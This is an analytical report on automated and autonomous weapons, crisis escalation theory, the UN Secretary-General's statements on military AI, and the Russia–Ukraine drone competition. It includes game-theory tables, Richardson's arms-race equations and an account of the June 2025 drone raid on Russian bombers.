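# Automated Weapons, Unpredictable Escalation and Weapons of Mass Destruction

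## What automated weapons are and how crises escalate

Automated weapons are weapons in which a machine performs one or more of the steps in using force, such as detecting, tracking, choosing or firing at a target. Armed forces have used simple versions, such as landmines, for well over a century. Better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) have since enabled machines to take over more of these steps. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and many governments have warned that this could drive arms races, make crises harder to control and add to the dangers of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These are separate causal claims, and testing them requires some terms from the law of weapons and the study of how wars start and grow.

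### Automated functions, autonomous weapons and decision support

Nearly every modern weapon has some automated functions. Conn et al. (2025) list navigation, obstacle avoidance, target identification and help with decisions among the functions that can run without a person. An autopilot that holds a drone steady in the wind does not make it an autonomous weapon, because a pilot still chooses where it goes and whether it fires.

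The term "autonomous weapon" covers a narrower group. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives a working definition that some states have borrowed. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. A landmine works this way without AI. A more elaborate example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun on US Navy ships. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, explains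 that a crew can set it to engage incoming missiles by itself, because the ship could be lost in the time a sailor needs to approve each shot.

A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions while a person formally decides. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, gives the example of camera software that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Such software is distinct from an autonomous weapon in principle, but the distinction is less clear when a tired operator approves every suggestion within seconds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

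No treaty defines autonomous weapons, and governments disagree about which weapons count. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a summary of governments' views, records that several states would exclude certain missile and aircraft defences because they consider these defensive and governed by fixed rules. The US government, by contrast, wrote its own definition with the Phalanx and the larger Aegis ship-defence system in mind. In September 2026, 128 countries meeting in Geneva agreed on a text, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text, which the lawyer Aurel Sari analyses in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. But according to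 an unofficial United Nations transcript of the session, the chair called this only a "working characterization", and Turkey put on record that it does not prejudge future understandings.

Human control is a person's real ability to understand, limit and stop a use of force. In the United Nations summary, governments say this requires enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the power to restrict its targets, area and running time, and a way to switch it off. They disagree about how much of this the law should require. Many states want control over every use of force, while one view in the same summary is that no single standard would be appropriate. Present practice is fairly cautious, with the obvious exception of mines. The ICRC finds that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and that armed forces typically use them against missiles,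 radars and warships, mostly away from civilians.

Weapons of mass destruction are a separate category, defined by a weapon's effects rather than by who or what fires it. In 1948, a UN commission on conventional arms set the usual definition: atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A weapon can belong to both categories, and several states told the United Nations that they feared autonomous weapons carrying nuclear or other such warheads. The clause about future weapons leaves open whether a very large drone attack could qualify.

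### The security dilemma

A state that arms to protect itself can make its neighbour feel less safe. The neighbour then arms in response, and the first state ends up no safer than before. Scholars of international politics call this the security dilemma. It can arise even when neither government wants a war, because each is unsure what the other will do with its weapons. If each side keeps arming in response to the other, the two are in an arms race.

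The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and states can't tell the two kinds of weapons apart. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that the autonomous weapons of the United States and China fit this worst case because both countries keep the technology secret and see rewards in moving first.

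This seems too sweeping for autonomous weapons in general. A ship's Phalanx gun, for example, is clearly defensive. Any new weapon can also set off the dilemma, which is why an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, leaves the dilemma out of its account of what is special about automation. Autonomy may make weapons harder to inspect, because satellite images can show how many missile launchers a country has but not whether a drone's software makes it wait for an order.

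### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The size of an act is a poor guide to whether it escalates a conflict. Richard Smoke, a theorist whose work The Forge draws on, argued that escalation happens when someone crosses a limit that both sides recognised, such as a border or an unspoken rule against killing the other side's soldiers.

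Suppose two countries, A and B, face each other across a river, and a shell from A's bank destroys a watchtower on B's. Here are three versions of what happened.

- A's government ordered the shot to raise the pressure on B. The escalation is deliberate.
- A's commander ordered the shot as a mild warning, knowing the tower to be empty. But B's generals relied on that tower to see an invasion coming. They take its loss for the start of one, and mobilise. The escalation is inadvertent: A meant the act, but B read it as far more hostile than A intended.
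- A gun crew on exercise typed in the wrong coordinates, and nobody in A meant to hit anything. If B shells the crew in return, the escalation is accidental.

B sees the same ruined tower in every version and has to guess which one is true. The guess matters because the remedies differ. A threat of retaliation might have prevented the deliberate shot, but it would have done nothing about the wrong coordinates. In that case, a quick phone call and a credible apology would help more.

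### Crisis stability

A crisis can be dangerous even when both governments prefer peace. Crisis stability is the condition in which no side gains by striking first or fears that it must. It depends a good deal on whether each side's forces would survive an attack. The table below uses invented numbers, with 0 for peace and −100 for ruin. Each pair gives the result for side A, then side B.

| What the two states do | Forces that a first strike can destroy | Second-strike forces on both sides |
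|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A strikes, B waits | −20, −100 | −100, −100 |
| A waits, B strikes | −100, −20 | −100, −100 |
| Both strike | −60, −60 | −100, −100 |

In the middle column, the forces might be bombers parked on open airfields. A prefers not to attack a peaceful B, since 0 is better than −20. But if A thinks there is a probability *p* that B is about to strike, waiting gives A an expected result of −100*p*, while striking gives −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −20 − 40*p*. Striking is therefore less bad when *p* is greater than one third. At *p* = 0.5, A expects −40 from striking and −50 from waiting. B can make the same calculation, and each knows that the other can, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. This can lead to war even when both states prefer peace.

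In the right-hand column, each side has a second-strike force: nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines hidden at sea. A now loses 100 if it strikes, whatever B does, and an expected 100*p* if it waits. Waiting is better unless *p* is 1, so A no longer has a reason to hurry.

The model is crude because it leaves out limited wars and false alarms and assumes that leaders act on calculation. A second-strike force calms a crisis only while both sides believe it would survive a first strike, and it does not prevent errors such as a gun crew entering the wrong coordinates.

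### Four ways automation could matter

The most familiar worry is speed. Leys describes autonomy as both a cause and an effect of faster warfare, because once one side's weapons react faster than a person can, the other side has a reason to remove people from its own decisions too. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* warns that uncontrolled speed could escalate conflicts unpredictably, and some writers imagine a "flash war" in which interacting machines escalate the fighting faster than anyone can intervene. In the terms of the table, A would have less time to find out what *p* really is. On the other hand, automation may improve information. Sacks counts more sensors and faster analysis among its benefits because they reduce a commander's uncertainty. A missile defence that works can also give a government more time to decide, since it is under less pressure to answer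 at once if its ships have survived the first salvo. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger, and the answer depends largely on whether armed forces use the time they save to deliberate or to fire sooner.

Automated weapons may also do things that their owners did not expect. Conn et al. point out that an error in one component can set off errors in others, and that complexity grows with the number of components. Leys adds that each side can test its own system at home, but not how that system will behave against an enemy's, and that new models replace old ones before anyone has learned much from the encounters. Leys also argues that making a weapon perfectly predictable would not solve the problem, because a more adaptable enemy could exploit its predictability.

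Some governments, however, told the United Nations that machines would avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state. This is a serious point, because people do panic and misread screens. The Forge replies that the right measure is how many serious errors go unnoticed, not the error rate, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The same weapon could make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them are not caught in time.

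A third possibility is that automation makes force easier to use. Sacks argues that leaders face lower political barriers to military action when they risk machines instead of soldiers. The Forge calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for taking bigger risks when someone else bears the consequences. The table roughly illustrates the effect. If the attacker loses 10 instead of 20 by striking a waiting opponent, A prefers to strike once *p* passes one fifth instead of one third. But automation could also calm a crisis, because a government that has lost a drone and no people may find it easier not to retaliate. The Forge reports that players in wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg retaliated less aggressively for the loss of drones than for the loss of crewed aircraft. Automation could plausibly produce more incidents but milder ones, and the net effect on the risk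 of war would then depend on how often a mild incident escalates.

The last way a crisis can escalate is through misread signals of intent. Governments in a crisis treat each other's military moves as signals, but a move made by a machine may not reflect any government's intent. Mistaking an error for a deliberate signal is an old problem. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers and crew. The Forge blames the ship's Aegis system for the misidentification, but the US Navy's own inquiry found that the system had displayed the right data and that the crew had misread them. Iran's leaders called the attack deliberate, but no wider war with the United States followed. Later that month, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq.

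Automation might even make some signals clearer. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by autonomous ships that will fire on any vessel that comes within a set distance. If the ships reliably do this and the approaching fleet knows it, the blockade acts as a tripwire, and nobody needs to wonder whether an admiral will lose their nerve. Sacks considers this the most stable of four arrangements. In the other three, the weapons do not perform as their owner says, the approaching side does not know what to believe, or both. But with a tripwire, nobody can make an exception for a captain who comes too close by mistake.

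## What the UN Secretary-General has said

Most of the UN's written warnings about automated weapons and escalation are in two documents, each titled "Report of the Secretary-General". The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, had asked António Guterres to collect governments' views, and a summary of their replies takes up most of the main text. His own conclusions are a small part at the end of each report, and he argues mainly from law and morality. All the claims in these reports about arms races and escalation come from governments. Guterres has made some of the same claims elsewhere, often in different words.

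### The 2024 report on autonomous weapons

The United Nations issued the first report, document A/79/88, in July 2024. It deals only with autonomous weapons, and its main claims about war and peace take up two paragraphs. In paragraph 40, several states warned that these weapons could lower the threshold for using force, which could make conflicts more frequent and more intense. Several also saw a risk of escalation because the weapons are unpredictable. In connection with this risk, the summary lists interactions between machines, faster warfare, fewer military casualties for the state that uses the weapons, and war between unequal sides. States also feared that autonomous weapons "might become the objects of an arms race". In paragraph 41, several states warned that autonomous weapons carrying nuclear warheads or other weapons of mass destruction could raise the risk of nuclear war and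 undermine strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little pressure to strike first in a crisis or to enlarge their arsenals.

Unpredictability is an odd heading for all of these concerns. Interactions between machines may well be hard to predict, but even a perfectly predictable weapon can speed up a battle or keep its owner's soldiers out of danger. Claims about speed and casualties therefore need separate evidence.

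The wording also makes it unclear how common each view was. "Several States" has no stated minimum, and "the view was expressed" could refer to a single government. The annex, however, names who sent each reply. Argentina, for example, wrote that an arms race in autonomous weapons could make international security more fragile and widen technological gaps between countries. Argentina was predicting these effects, not reporting ones it had observed.

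Governments also listed possible benefits, including more precise attacks, better protection of civilians and less danger to a state's own personnel. The summary lists less danger to personnel as a cause of escalation too. It could be both, because of the moral hazard described earlier.

Several states considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and saw no need for a new treaty. A government can hold this view and still accept that autonomous weapons are destabilising. No state in the summary argues that these weapons would make crises calmer.

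In his own conclusions (paragraphs 88 to 93), Guterres notes a widespread concern that autonomous weapons could change warfare and erode the law, and he calls human control essential for accountability, legal compliance and ethical decisions. He does not repeat the claims about escalation, an arms race or weapons of mass destruction. He asks for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. His central reason is moral, and it would hold even if autonomous weapons made war less likely. He calls machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He had used nearly the same words at a technology conference in Portugal in November 2018, according to *UN head calls for a ban*, a page by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against these weapons.

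### The 2025 report on military AI

The second report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78), came out in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, calls it the Secretary-General's first report on the subject. The General Assembly had asked for a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, so most of the replies concern uses such as intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and logistics. Quoting them as statements about weapons that select their own targets would misrepresent them.

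Some of the worries are the same, however. In paragraph 17, several states say that military AI could increase the risk of misunderstanding, miscalculation and unintended escalation, because operations become faster and larger or because the technology fails. They add that this could lower the threshold for using force, and several fear an arms race. Someone also suggested that AI could shift the balance from defence to offence, one of the two conditions that Jervis thought made the security dilemma worse.

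Paragraphs 24 and 25 cover weapons of mass destruction. Several states were concerned that AI could be used in nuclear command, control and communications, which comprises the sensors, links, procedures and people used to warn of nuclear attack and to order and control the use of nuclear weapons. Several also feared that AI could help states or armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, particularly biological weapons. The summary also includes the opposing view that AI could help curb the spread of such weapons.

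Governments said more about benefits to peace than they had in 2024. Several thought AI could help calm a conflict by giving a better picture of events, and several thought it could help check whether states were keeping arms control agreements. The summary lists speed as a chief advantage of AI but also as the first concern, because it leaves less time for decisions. Some states saw no present need for new law, and others objected that "meaningful human control" was poorly defined. Argentina warned of a lower threshold for force and less time for human decisions, but in the same reply it opposed premature rules that might limit defensive technology.

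Guterres's conclusions again leave out the arms race and escalation. He acknowledges that AI could make military operations more accurate and reduce human error, and he calls human responsibility and accountability the main challenge. But this time he adds two paragraphs on weapons of mass destruction.

In paragraph 59, he urges all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision on nuclear use, presumably because he believes machines would decide less well or less legitimately. This is narrower than the worry that states expressed, since a president could satisfy paragraph 59 by personally deciding to launch, even if the decision rested on a false warning from a machine. The summary mentions a broader commitment by some nuclear-armed states to keep humans involved in actions critical to "informing" the decision as well as carrying it out. The General Assembly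 later took up the subject in resolution 80/23.

In paragraph 60, Guterres writes that AI "can lower the barrier" for states and others to develop or acquire chemical and biological weapons. This is the only causal claim of its kind that he makes in his own name in the conclusions of either report. It concerns AI in general, not automated weapons. The typical case would be a person who asks a chatbot for help or uses software to design a molecule, with no machine selecting or firing at targets. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not reduce this risk.

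### How his wording has changed since 2018

Outside these two reports, Guterres has made several of the claims himself. His most consistent claim is that machines make force easier to use. The United Nations' *Agenda for Disarmament* (2019), which he launched in May 2018, warns that autonomy and remote operation could create "perceptions of casualty-free warfare" and so lower the threshold for force. The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2024), a report of his that is not a summary of governments' views, applies the same reasoning to armed drones, whose operators seem to run less risk. In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly appealed against designing weapons "that make it easier to wage war".

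Guterres spoke of an arms race as a possibility in 2018 and as a fact by 2024. At the 2018 launch, he said that new technologies could "start a new arms race", according to the text on Scoop, a New Zealand news site. In December 2024, he told the Security Council that the "AI arms race creates fertile ground for misunderstanding, miscalculation and mistakes", according to its official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). The 2026 appeal describes a race towards more autonomy in weapons as "already well underway".

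That may be true, but the appeal gives no figures and does not say which states are reacting to which. Armies could all adopt a technology at the same time because it is cheap and useful, which would look much like a race. The UN and the Red Cross had also not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons, according to *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The appeal uses the word "escalation" for the loss of human control, not for the growth of a conflict. It does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

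Guterres has said less about unpredictability. The 2018 agenda says that autonomous weapons may do things nobody expected or can explain, whereas it calls older automatic weapons, such as landmines and the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War, reliably predictable. The contrast seems overdrawn, since nobody can predict a landmine's victims. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), Guterres warned that some AI systems could create security risks "by accident". His example was social media rather than a weapon, but he also called malfunctioning AI a large concern.

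Guterres has changed how broadly he would restrict AI in nuclear weapons. In the 2023 speech he said that human control of these weapons should never be withdrawn. In December 2024 he said that the world must avoid the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs", which, taken literally, would rule out even software that sorts radar signals for a human analyst. In the June 2025 report he asked only that humans make the decision to use nuclear weapons. He repeated that narrower demand to the Security Council in September 2025, according to the UN transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

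The claim about chemical and biological weapons has changed the most. The 2018 agenda warned that synthetic biology and genome editing would ease access to prohibited weapons, but did not mention AI in that connection. In 2023 Guterres called the interaction between AI and biotechnology "deeply alarming" but did not say what it would do. He also said that barriers were low for criminals and terrorists, though he seems to have meant barriers to using AI, not to making a weapon. According to a footnote in the 2024 science report, experts were still debating how much open-source models, which anyone can download, would help malicious users.

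Less than a year later, paragraph 60 stated that AI "can" lower the barrier. Seven weeks after that, the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2025) went back to "could". This second science report is the most specific of his texts on the subject. It says that biological design tools might help someone make an agent that export controls do not cover, while language models might reduce the expertise needed by helping people find materials and information. It adds that AI could strengthen chemical forensics. The report cites tests by the research organisation RAND and the AI company OpenAI but does not give the results. In September 2025 Guterres told the Security Council that AI "must never" lower barriers to prohibited weapons, without saying whether it already does.

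Some speakers at the Council disagreed with him. At the December 2024 meeting, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current AI posed a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He was speaking of models that, in his view, could not really reason or plan, so his remark is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In September 2025, by contrast, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed easier development of chemical and biological weapons among the risks of misuse. Governments were also divided. According to the UN press summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Pakistan's defence minister said that AI lowers the threshold for using force and shortens the time for diplomacy, and cited his country's recent fighting with India. The US representative rejected any centralised international control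 of AI and called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress.

The Secretary-General does not appear to have followed the 2025 report on military AI with another in 2026. A report he issued in July, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (United Nations, 2026), concerns a programme on confidence-building measures, the steps that states take to reassure one another. The General Assembly instead arranged three days of informal talks on the 2025 report. In a resolution quoted by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it asked that office to write a factual summary of the talks. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants in the June talks repeated the warning about faster decisions and unintended escalation. The United States did not attend, and Russia opposed any binding measures.

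### The claims to test

None of these texts measures the effects of automated weapons, for example by comparing crises with and without them or by counting malfunctions that led to retaliation. This is hardly a fault in the two main reports, since the General Assembly had asked for views. But their long list of worried governments does not establish that the danger is real. Worry about an arms race is a partial exception, because a government that expects its rivals to race has a reason to start early.

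The statements by Guterres and the states contain eight claims, some of them only implicit. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Who has made it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals build automated weapons because the other side does | States in both reports; Guterres in 2018, 2024 and 2026 | One side's gains prompt the other's, beyond what both would have bought anyway |
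| Governments use force more readily when machines take the risks | States in both reports; Guterres in 2018, 2024 and 2026 | More attacks with uncrewed weapons than with crewed ones in similar disputes |
| Automation leaves people too little time to stop an escalation | States in both reports | People who would have intervened but could not do so in time |
| Malfunctions and unexpected actions make conflicts grow | States in both reports; Guterres, in 2018 and 2023, on the errors but not their effect on a conflict | An error by a machine, and retaliation because of it |
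| Opposing machines set each other off | States in 2024 | Harmful behaviour that appears only when the systems meet |
| AI in nuclear command raises the risk of nuclear war | States in 2025; Guterres from 2023 to 2025, mostly by implication | Errors that a machine would pass on and a person would catch, in greater number than the reverse |
| Autonomous weapons that carry weapons of mass destruction raise the risk of nuclear war | States in 2024 | Real or planned weapons of this kind, and rivals who change their forces or plans in response |
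| AI makes chemical and biological weapons easier to acquire | States and Guterres in 2025 | People who do better at the necessary tasks with AI than without it |

Almost all of the original statements contain "could" or "may". Taken literally, such a statement is true if the effect happens even once, and no number of uneventful years would refute it. More useful questions are how often the effect occurs, how large it is, and whether people would have done better in the machine's place.

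## The drone competition between Russia and Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best available test of the first claim in the table, that rivals build automated weapons because their opponents do. Since 2022 each army has fielded drones, found ways to stop the other's, and then changed its own. Much of this is public, but many of the figures come from officials and companies with reasons to exaggerate.

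### Move and countermove

Both armies began with drones that a person flew by radio. The first-person-view (FPV) drone became the most important type. It is a small aircraft that carries an explosive charge and a camera, and its pilot steers by watching live video. Ukraine turned to FPV drones partly because they cost a few hundred dollars each and it was short of artillery shells, reasons that had little to do with Russian drones.

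Drone production grew very quickly. Vladimir Putin said that Russia made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that its forces received more than 1.5 million in 2024. Ukrainian officials said their country made 2.2 million in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. By mid-2025, FPV and other short-range attack drones caused up to 80% of casualties along the front, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Long-range attacks also grew, and on the night of 13 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 drones at Ukrainian cities, by President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's count.

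The first countermeasure was jamming, which drowns out the pilot's radio commands with noise. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. A drone is most vulnerable to a jammer beside its target just before it hits, because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 km away and the jammer is equally powerful, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger than the pilot's when the drone has 500 metres to go.

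One answer to jamming was the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The pilot's commands travel through the cable instead of by radio, so jamming cannot block them. Ukrainian troops recovered Russian examples in spring 2024. Russia used them in large numbers in its Kursk region that August, and Ukrainian units were flying many of their own by early 2025. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees.

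The other answer was to let the drone finish the attack alone. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters watched a test of the Lupynis, a Ukrainian drone already in service with dozens of units. A pilot flew it towards an old car and selected the car on a screen. Once the drone had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone followed the moving car by itself. Its onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, where jamming is worst. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, it cuts the number of drones needed for each hit from about 6.7 to about 1.3.

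A similar exchange took place at long range. Ukraine built cheap interceptor drones to stop Russia's slow propeller-driven ones, and Russia switched to jet engines. Of the 77 drones Russia launched overnight before 2 December 2026, 52 were jet-powered, according to Ukrainian air force figures reported in *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026). By then, a Ukrainian laser had shot down its first jet-powered drone (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

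The length of these cycles depends on what has to change. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress that the Excalibur, an American satellite-guided shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when it first arrived in Ukraine and 6% six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming. New hardware took longer. Ukraine needed most of a year to match Russia's fibre-optic drones in quantity. Autonomy has been slower still. Kryzhanivska dates the start of Russian work on autonomous guidance to 2023, about three years before the attacks on Kyiv described below.

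### What machines choose for themselves

The Lupynis that NPR saw is not an autonomous weapon in this report's sense, because a person picked the car as its target. It is closer to a guided missile. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin explain that some governments, including India and Japan, want any definition to require that the machine also *identify* possible targets, and warn that looser wording would cover guided missiles.

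But the step from following a target to choosing one is small. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the Lupynis, told NPR that this kind of software can also choose a target, although the head of his test team insisted that humans do so on their drones. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026), a Ukrainian user praises software that sees a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot does, and marks it with a box. The pilot may still formally decide, but mostly about things the software has already found. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Every lost signal is a reason to hand over control earlier in the flight.

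In mid-2025, neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Kryzhanivska made stronger claims in December 2026, writing that the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December used autonomous guidance and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones use widely available single-board computers, one of which costs about $100.

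Electronic warfare can push these drones off target but cannot bring them down or redirect them, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy on military technology, cited in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026). *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes two versions of what happens next. The standard program has the drone keep looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another has it strike wherever it is.

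If Beskrestnov is right, a drone running the standard program is an autonomous weapon by almost any definition. A drone running the other program does not select targets, and is closer to a bomb with a broken guidance system. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people. It is very hard for outside observers to tell whether a planner chose that roof, software chose it, or the drone was lost.

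The same doubt affects diplomacy. A drone strike on 2 December damaged the German embassy, and Berlin summoned the Russian ambassador. Rob Lee, a military analyst whom Skuratov cites, sees the strikes on central Kyiv as a deliberate change of tactics by a government more willing to take risks. This explanation seems at least as likely as a software fault, because Russia chose to send such drones over a district full of embassies. But a government that wanted to deny intent could now plausibly blame the software.

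Experts cited by Larson (2026) in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* said that, as of August 2026, nobody had confirmed that fully autonomous weapons had directly targeted people. In the same article, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC says that autonomous weapons are already in use on the battlefield. This appears to contradict the Associated Press story mentioned earlier, which said that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any such use. The ICRC's broad definition, which covers many air defences, may explain the difference. Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly in September that AI could start leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, which suggests that he did not think it was doing so yet.

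The best-supported conclusion is that drones routinely complete attacks on their own after people have picked the targets. Ukrainian sources report that some Russian drones now pick targets too, and these reports are credible but not independently confirmed.

### Richardson's equations

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Let *x* and *y* be the quantities of arms that two states hold:

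dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a state's arsenal grows. In the first equation, *k* is how strongly the state reacts to its rival's arms, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* covers every other motive, such as ambition or an old grievance. In the second, *l*, *b* and *h* are the rival's counterparts to *k*, *a* and *g*.

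In an invented example, both states start with empty arsenals, *a* = *b* = 0.6, *g* = *h* = 1, and *k* = *l*. The two arsenals are then always equal, so the first equation becomes dx/dt = (*k* − 0.6)x + 1. If *k* = 0.5, growth is 1 − 0.1x, which falls toward zero as each arsenal approaches 10. If *k* = 0.7, growth is 1 + 0.1x, which keeps increasing as the arsenals grow.

| Time | Arms on each side, *k* = *l* = 0.5 | Arms on each side, *k* = *l* = 0.7 |
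|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

The arsenals settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Here *ab* is 0.36, while *kl* is 0.25 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

The two columns look fairly similar at first, so a tenfold rise in Russian drone production within a year is weak evidence of a runaway race. Any large programme grows fast when it starts from almost nothing.

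A worse problem with using production figures as a test is that two states can reach the same levels without reacting to each other. Suppose neither state reacts to the other, so *k* = *l* = 0, but each has strong reasons of its own to arm, so *g* = *h* = 6. Each again ends up with 10. Russia and Ukraine both had such reasons, since they were fighting a war and drones were a cheap way to destroy vehicles and kill soldiers. Ukraine would presumably have wanted millions of FPV drones even if Russia had built none.

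Richardson's model also leaves out the quality of weapons. A countermeasure can make the other side's weapons less effective without changing the size of either side's stock. A hundred Excalibur shells would have scored about 70 hits in one month and 6 soon afterwards, but *x* would be 100 both times. Kryzhanivska reports a Ukrainian officer's view that medium-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kg can no longer disrupt supply lines, and that either FPV drones or medium-range drones with warheads of 20 kg or more now handle most tasks.

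The equations also leave out secrecy. They assume that each state knows what the other has, but real governments respond to estimates. If both states in the example overestimate the other's arsenal by 40%, a true *k* of 0.5 has the same effect as 0.7, and a race that would have settled at 10 grows without limit. This could matter a good deal for autonomous weapons because their software is hard to inspect. Secrecy can also slow a race, since a state does not react to a weapon it has not noticed.

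Richardson described the model's equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations also leave out budget limits and battle losses, which matter greatly in a war where armies use up drones almost as fast as factories make them.

The designs are more convincing evidence that the two sides are reacting to each other. Trailing several kilometres of glass fibre behind a drone reduces its range and payload, and the only reason to do it is to get around jamming. Jet engines make little sense for a cheap attack drone unless something is chasing it. The two sides have also copied each other's organisation. Zelenskyy ordered a separate branch of the armed forces for drones in February 2024, and Russia announced its own that December. Russia and Ukraine clearly react to each other in what they build, but it is uncertain how far this extends to the quantity.

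### The June 2025 raid on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used drones to attack Russia's nuclear forces at airbases deep inside the country, after 18 months of preparation. According to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, the SBU smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and trucked 117 FPV drones close to the bases in wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. The drones reached four bases. The explosives meant for a fifth, Ukrainka in the far east, went off on the way.

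Human pilots did most of the flying. Federico Borsari, in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that pilots in Ukraine received live video and sent commands over Russia's own mobile phone networks. The drones ran ArduPilot, free autopilot software long used by hobbyists, which kept them stable and could follow a pre-set route. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and switched to AI to continue along the planned route, and that warheads detonated automatically when drones touched their designated targets.

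Later accounts often claim more than this. The Business Insider headline says the AI found and struck targets, whereas the SBU's statement describes a route and a target that people had chosen beforehand. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that the planners trained software to hit the planes' weak spots using old Russian aircraft in museums. Borsari thinks image recognition may have guided the final approach but acknowledges there is no direct evidence of it. The raid therefore succeeded mainly through smuggling and piloting, with automation as a backup.

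The losses are also in dispute. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft, and CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* accepted a figure of more than 40. US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). Janes matched videos of the attack to satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. That makes at most 22 aircraft hit, close to the American estimate. Russia's defence ministry admitted to fires at two bases and said that it had repelled attacks elsewhere.

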